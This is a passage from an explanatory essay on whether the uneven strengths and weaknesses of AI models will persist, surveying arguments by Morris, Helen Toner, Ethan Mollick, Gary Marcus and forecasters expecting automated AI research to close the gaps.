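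The later evidence is less direct in other areas. A model that learns a game while playing it is adapting, but this does not show that it could spend months in a job and keep what it learned. In the work on prime numbers, the word "helped" does not specify how much of the insight came from Astra. Progress is least visible in work that is hard to check, partly because few good tests of it exist. Strategic decisions, for example, may take years to succeed or fail, and even then other causes may explain the outcome.

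AISI mainly interviewed experts who think that scaling up language models will be enough to reach artificial general intelligence. Its list therefore gives less weight to the view that current methods cannot overcome some of these limitations.

### Whether unevenness will last

Morris and colleagues expect unevenness to last because they think it comes from how current networks are built and trained. They cite research from 2013 that found "intrinsic blind spots" in neural networks. If they are right, stronger models will keep failing in ways that people do not, especially on tasks that developers were not watching. They acknowledge that unevenness may instead be temporary, and that a sufficiently advanced system could direct its own learning to remove its weaknesses.

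Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also expects large gaps to persist. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* (2025), she notes that developers can check some answers more easily than others, and that some work depends on context a model does not have. On this view, even if models improve at both, they should remain better at self-contained, checkable problems than at work that depends on unwritten knowledge of an organisation. Giving a model that context should also help it with such work more than extra practice at mathematics would.

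In *The Shape of AI* (2025), Ethan Mollick argues that weak spots hold back whole systems and that developers concentrate on fixing them, so one narrow repair can suddenly make a system much more useful. The bottleneck formula likewise predicts jumps in practical usefulness after small technical changes, with no comparable jump in general ability.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks generalise poorly beyond their training examples. He thinks reliable systems will also need explicit rules and models of the world. If he is right, adding data will fix particular errors but leave related ones in place, and hybrid systems that combine neural networks with these components will do better on problems unlike those in training. Models that write and run code are already hybrids to some degree, so a fair test would have to specify in advance which tools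 make a system a hybrid.

Other forecasters expect AI research itself to close the gaps. According to Globaia, the six people who wrote the AI Futures Project's forecast all expected, in November 2026, that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive during 2027. They gave a 35–65% chance that, before 2028, AI would be at least as good as the best human experts at almost every cognitive task. These forecasts assume nobody deliberately slows development. If they are right, weak skills should soon start to catch up, including those for which developers have not bought large sets of examples.

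*When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes a similar disagreement about research. Some observers see AI's growing role as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing tools. An early sign of full automation would be AI taking over the choice of research questions as well as the coding.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether an automated AI researcher could train skills whose results are slow to appear or disputed. Faster coding does not make a five-year business plan produce its results sooner. The researcher might get around this with good simulations, or by training on quicker tasks that transfer. The case for self-repair will be much stronger if these skills begin to improve as fast as mathematics, while Toner's explanation will look better if they fall further behind as AI research accelerates.
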